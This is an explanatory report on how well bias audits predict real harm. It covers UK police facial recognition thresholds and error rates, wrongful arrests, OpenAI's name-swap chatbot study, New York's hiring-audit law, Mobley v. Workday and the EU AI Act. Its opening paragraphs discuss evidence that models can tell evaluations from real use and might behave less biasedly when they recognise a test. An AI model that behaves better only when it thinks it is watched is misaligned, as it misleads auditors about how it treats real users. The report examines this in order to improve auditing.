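These shifts don't show that the models knew they were being tested, and Gao and Kreiss explicitly decline to claim that. Text that discusses gendered pronouns probably uses "they" more often than ordinary text does, so a model that imitates its training data would show the same shift. Asking a model for a gendered pronoun is also a different task from asking it for any word.

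Newer models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked about the source of each. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families beat the older ones.

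The transcripts covered many kinds of evaluation, so the result does not show how easily models recognise a bias test. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their answers as a result. Karvonen and Marks found less bias with the barer prompts, as one would expect if the models recognised a test and behaved better, but they did not ask the models whether any prompt looked like a test. To separate recognition from the effect of the added details, an auditor could write several prompts with the same company information, have the model rate how much each one seems like a test, and check whether the gap between swapped names shrinks as the ratings rise.

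## Evidence from systems in use

More realistic prompts make a test more like ordinary use, but only records of ordinary use can show whether the test's results predict harm. To test this, a researcher would need a system's audit score, evidence that the operator then used the same version with the same settings, and later outcomes for each group, such as arrests or job offers.

A researcher testing whether audit scores predict real-world outcomes would need several systems. A single system with a large audit gap and many complaints shows only that the two can occur together. Even with five systems, audit scores unrelated to outcomes would give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. She would also have to estimate what people would have decided without the software, since police officers and recruiters also make more errors for some groups than for others.

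An accurate audit can also look wrong in later records if the operator fixes the flaw before it causes the predicted harm.

### From false leads to arrests

Suppose a police force searches a database for people who are not in it, so every lead is false. It runs 10,000 searches for people in group A, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 5,000 for people in group B, with a rate of 1%. That produces 10 false leads for group A and 50 for group B. How many of them end in an arrest depends on several more steps:

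expected wrongful arrests = n × f × r × a

Here n is the number of searches, f the false positive rate, r the share of false leads that officers accept as a match, and a the share of accepted leads that end in an arrest. An audit of the software measures only f. These are the numbers of false leads that officers would accept under three assumptions about r:

| How officers check the leads | Group A | Group B |
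|---|---|---|
| They accept 10% of false leads in both groups | 1 | 5 |
| They accept 10% for A and 40% for B, whose faces they find harder to tell apart | 1 | 20 |
| They accept 10% for A and 2% for B, after a warning about the software | 1 | 1 |

The same audit result is compatible with all three rows. The number of false leads depends as much on the threshold as on how officers use the system. If a stricter threshold reduced both false positive rates to 0.01%, group A would get one false lead on average and group B would get 0.5, because the police search for group B less often.

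When police submit a photograph, the person at risk is the one whose stored photograph the software returns. That person usually, but not always, belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted photograph.

### A test of the UK's police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police search it about 25,000 times a month with images from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. The software comes from the German company Cognitec.

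The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. The laboratory reused photographs from its earlier test of NEC's software for London's Metropolitan Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The photographs show 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

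With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates when the person is not in the gallery. The next table shows results at five thresholds. The second column is the share of searches that found a person who was in the gallery, and the other columns are false positive rates in searches for people who were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
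|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women gave false positives about 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is very imprecise because the rate for white women seems to come from a single search, and the margin of error on the rate for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%. The ratio also depends on the threshold. At 0.70 it is only about 5, although the gap between the two groups is wider, at 57 percentage points compared with 10 at 0.80.

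The strictest threshold, 0.90, removes the false positives, but the software then misses more matches for some groups than for others. It found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, but it does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to say which threshold the police use. Published figures suggest that it is about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office writes that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, and in the laboratory's results that happens only in this range, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office's description of the bias as confined to "a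 limited set of circumstances" is therefore hard to accept, unless those circumstances include ordinary police use.

### From the laboratory to the real database

The laboratory's rates can't be applied to police work, because its photographs were sharp and mostly face-on, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a still from a shop's camera is usually much worse. The laboratory notes that a change in image quality may require a different threshold.

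The real gallery is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery and has a different mix of people. The laboratory cites arrest figures in which Black women make up 1% of the people in these six groups and white men 69%. If the real gallery has the same mix, it holds about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test gallery and more than 400 times as many of white men. More pictures mean more chances of a false match, so false positives are more common for everybody, and the real gap between these two groups is probably narrower than in the table.

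The mix of people whom police search for also affects who appears in false positives. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top candidates in false positives and white men 4%. When it weighted the searches to match arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concludes that the mix of searches can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does.

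That is true of the totals, but the errors still fall disproportionately on some groups. With the arrest weighting, Black women account for 1% of the searches and 9% of the wrong top candidates. For Asian men, the figures are 7% and 27%. The weighting reduces the number of Black women who come under suspicion, but it doesn't make the software any fairer to them.

The laboratory did not test the officers who check the results, which it describes as beyond the scope of its evaluation. This careful official test of a system in national use therefore gives a value for f in the formula above, for one set of photographs, but not for r or a.

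### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the results came out. Wilding and Boffey report that the chiefs learned of it from the laboratory's review in September 2024, and that their council then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic had stopped working, and the council reversed the change the following month.

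At 25,000 searches a month, that means searches with a potential match fell from 14,000 to 3,500. Whether the reversal was defensible depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, and nobody seems to have published that number. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the rate of correct matches by about 7 percentage points, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were false. But blurred images can score low even when the match is right, so the police may also have lost many good leads. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias, which can't be determined from these figures.

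The deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data protection authority, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office responded to the findings by buying a new algorithm from Idemia, while the police reissued their guidance on checking matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the algorithm has settings with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found everyone it should have found and returned no false positives for any group. Cognitec's software also had no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, but it missed 8% of the people it should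 have found. Idemia's algorithm apparently avoids that trade-off, at least on photographs of similar quality.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to look at how officers use the results. The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises its findings. Police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a match without enough other checks, and forces did not always record their use of the technology. This is the best evidence so far on how officers use the results. It shows that the checks sometimes fail, but not how often or for whom.

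### Wrongful arrests

According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database as of November 2025. But *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes a statement from the association that represents police and crime commissioners, which said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

On 8 January 2026 police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he had never visited the city where it took place. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury says looked ten years younger. Police held Choudhury for nearly ten hours. He is seeking damages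 from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

The case is consistent with the laboratory's results, in which Asian men had a false positive rate of 5.3% at a threshold of 0.80 and white men had no false positives. The human checks also failed. Home Office rules require both a trained operator and an investigating officer to compare the faces, and then to look for other evidence. But the case doesn't show how much the software's bias was to blame, because a system with equal error rates would also return some Asian men by mistake.

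American cases raise the same difficulty. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after a face recognition search matched an old driving-licence photograph of him to security footage. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition search alone.

Counting such cases does not give a rate. That would require the number of wrongful arrests in each group and the number of searches or false leads that could have led to them, and both are missing. People may never learn that a face search led the police to them, and if the officers kept no record, nobody can find out later. The known cases are mostly those that reached a lawyer or a journalist. Suppose eight of ten known wrongful arrests were of Black people. The software might be worse on Black faces, the police might search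 for Black suspects more often, or officers might check those leads less carefully, and the count would not show which explanation was right.

Counts of wrongful arrests also leave out other harms. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras misidentified him. They did not arrest him, so such a count would not include his case.

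### Swapped names on real conversations

Chatbots leave a fuller record than police searches because the company keeps both the request and the reply. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used such records to examine whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. ChatGPT may have stored a user's name after the user mentioned it.

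The researchers took real requests and generated replies to each under different names, for example a typical woman's name and a typical man's. This combines the two audit designs, because the comparisons are counterfactual (only the name changes) but the mix of requests matches real use. A difference in replies therefore affects the average more if it occurs in a common kind of request than in a rare one.

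To protect users' privacy, a second language model read the replies and judged whether the differences within a pair reflected a harmful stereotype. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race.

The study covered six models, 66 kinds of task, two genders and four racial groups. Overall answer quality did not differ with the user's name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task with older models. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, produced the most stereotypes. When asked for simple "ECE" projects, an older model took "ECE" to mean early childhood education if the user had a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering if the user had a man's name.

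A rate of 0.1% is low for one user, but across a service of this size it adds up to a large number of replies, a million in every billion. The rate is also an average over tasks, and somebody who uses a chatbot mainly to write fiction would see stereotypes more often than somebody who uses it to fix spreadsheets.

The design removes most of the realism gap in other name-swap tests. It doesn't compare the service that women and men actually receive, because swapping the name doesn't change the request. If women and men ask for different things, and the model is worse at some of them, the swap won't detect it. The researchers also didn't track what people did with the answers. A student who received projects for the wrong subject may have noticed and asked again, or may have been influenced by the suggestion. Outsiders can't repeat the study, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

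### Hiring audits that the law requires

New York City's ordinance on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, is the best-known attempt to make employers measure gaps between groups in the systems they use. Employers may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

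The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. This is done for each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and for their combinations. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a low ratio can remain legal under this law if the employer publishes the result.

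The city's rules normally require historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. An auditor may use test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and the published summary must then explain why test data was used and how the auditor obtained it. The rules define test data as any data that is not historical, so generated CVs could qualify. An employer that is new to a tool may also rely on other employers' records, but the tool's ratios could be quite different for its own applicants and jobs.

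Records of real use are the right starting point for predicting harm, but the impact ratio covers only the tool's step in the hiring process. It doesn't show whom the employer eventually hired, and it doesn't account for candidates' qualifications.

Few employers publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, and those that use no such tool have nothing to publish. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the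 same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The published ratios are therefore a poor sample for research. An employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide its tool is out of scope, so tools with large gaps are probably missing from the reports more often than tools with small ones.

Companies can also audit themselves with generated applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. Language models write CVs with no sign of the applicant's identity, then add one signal at a time, such as gender, age or disability. The audit calculates nine measures, including the flip rate and an impact ratio, and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

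In an illustration with 100 base candidates and five jobs, the changes in score and the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance for every signal. Two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral version of the CVs, which had no added signal. That result can't be evidence of bias against a group, so a borderline label alone is a weak guide to harm. The illustration did not measure later hiring, but a staffing firm could do so by comparing such scores with its records of who got interviews and jobs.

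### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit may make some of those records public. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and that every employer turned him down. He says one rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

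Workday replied that employers make the decisions and that it only supplies the tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software screens people out. She dismissed the claim that Workday discriminates intentionally. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 and over can join if they applied through Workday since September 2020 and the software denied them a recommendation. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period.

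These rulings decided who may sue and on what theory, not whether the software disadvantages older applicants. A string of rejections can't show whether it does, just as a list of wrongful arrests can't show how often they happen. The lawyers would need to know what the software recommended for applicants of different ages with similar qualifications, and whom the employers then interviewed. If the court obtains that information, the case will come closer to testing predictive validity than any published hiring audit has. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have helped Mobley with the age claim, because the law requires figures for sex and race but not age.

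### Synthetic data first in the EU AI Act

The group labels in such records raise a legal problem in Europe, where data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company that wants to know whether its system fails more often for one ethnic group may need data on people's ethnic origin, which it is not normally allowed to use.

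Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for evaluating job applicants, process special categories of data as an exception. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough to do this effectively. The company must also limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data.

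Under the Act, synthetic data comes first, but only where it works. A supplier can reasonably argue that it often doesn't, since even generated faces that rank models well have not been shown to reproduce the gaps between groups. But a supplier that wants to avoid an awkward finding could cite the same rule as a reason never to look at real data. The condition matters less for comparisons by sex or age. Neither is a special category, so a supplier that checks for gaps between women and men does not need this exception for the labels themselves.

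In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The proposal kept the condition about synthetic and anonymised data.

### The study that nobody has done

No published study appears to have tested, across several systems, whether counterfactual scores or group gaps in natural datasets predict later outcomes by group. So there is no evidence yet that either kind of audit predicts harm better than the other, and no basis for converting a flip rate, such as 5%, into an expected number of lost jobs or wrongful arrests.

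Existing work covers separate parts of the path from a system's output to its effect on people. The National Physical Laboratory measured group gaps for a system in national use but did not track what came of the leads. OpenAI ran a counterfactual test on real requests without tracking what happened to the users afterward. Audits under Local Law 144 report selection rates from real use. They usually include neither a counterfactual test nor a record of who got the job.

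The UK's new search service could connect some of these parts. The Home Office says it will monitor how well and how fairly the Idemia algorithm works in use. The government also plans a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November. If forces recorded, for every search, the candidates returned, the officers' decision and what happened to anyone they wrongly suspected, researchers could work out r and a for each group. These records would cover only one system, so researchers would also need similar records from other countries or from the software it replaces. They would then need a counterfactual score for each system, which nobody has published for Cognitec's or Idemia's.
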